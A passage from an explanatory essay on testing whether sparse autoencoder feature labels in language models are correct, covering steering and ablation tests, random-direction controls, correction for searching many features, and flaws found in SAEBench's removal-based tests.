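Bal's first steering test had missed these effects because of a sign error. The matching step ignores whether two directions point the same way or opposite ways, but the test always pushed upwards. In a check on a model where the match was opposite, the push drove the output below zero and the network's last step cut it off at zero, so the test reported an effect of exactly 0.0 for a good match. *Many Are My Names* (2026) steers language-model features in both directions and finds, in a related pattern, that features for narrative text bring out the assistant character when pushed down.

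The numbers come from one author and a toy network with no later layers between the intervention and the output. Bal also tried the tests on a public SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven concepts matched a feature, even with the threshold lowered to 0.5, and one of the seven matched features never fired. The median specificities were 1.6 for ablation and 2.2 for steering, so the intended effect in this real model was only modestly larger than the side effects, though seven features are too few to give a reliable rate.

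### Controls that make wrong labels fail

In the invented example, the aim is to bring the 60% down towards 10%. Comparing the labeled feature with random directions that disturb the model by the same amount helps by ruling out successes that almost any push would cause. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found that such directions alone reduced the word variety of the steered text by about a third, so they are not a neutral baseline. The labeled feature therefore has to outperform the random directions, not just the unsteered model.

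The control also has to account for the search, because a researcher who tries many features and keeps the best may keep one that passed by luck. If a meaningless feature passes a test 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). To correct for this, we can run the same search over random directions, or choose the feature on one set of prompts and test it on another. The second remedy works only if meaningless features that pass on the first set are no more likely than others to pass on the second. For claims about whole SAEs, Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the three frozen versions on the same data, scoring them on every measure used to support the claim, and repeating with several seeds.

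Neither control detects a label that is nearly right, such as "Morocco" for the "mor" feature. Detecting one requires prompts on which the rival labels predict different outputs, along with steering by features that have similar labels or decoder directions. A blind judge, like the one in Gur-Arieh and colleagues' output test, could instead be asked to pick the real label from among those of similar features.

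In principle, removing a feature is a stricter test than steering with it. Karvonen and colleagues note that steering a few features can change behaviour even when a concept is spread over many, whereas setting features to zero removes the concept only if we have found all the features that carry it. But correct labels also fail the removal test more often, because other features may carry the same concept and hide the effect of removing one. *Many Are My Names* avoids ablation for this reason.

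Tests based on removal also need checking. Two tests in SAEBench set features to zero and measure how well simple classifiers still work on the SAE's output. Chanin found that when the tests removed 500 features, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, as if an untrained SAE were better. On artificial data, a perfect SAE, built from the true features, scored below 11 of 35 trained ones on one of the tests. Chanin couldn't check RAVEL this way because RAVEL needs a real language model, whose true features nobody knows.

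A control can be worth using even if it makes right labels fail more often. Suppose a stricter version of the invented test passes 60% of right labels and only 5% of wrong ones. A success then raises our belief that the label is right from 0.5 to 0.92, higher than with either version above. A failure lowers it only to 0.30, so we could confidently reject fewer labels.
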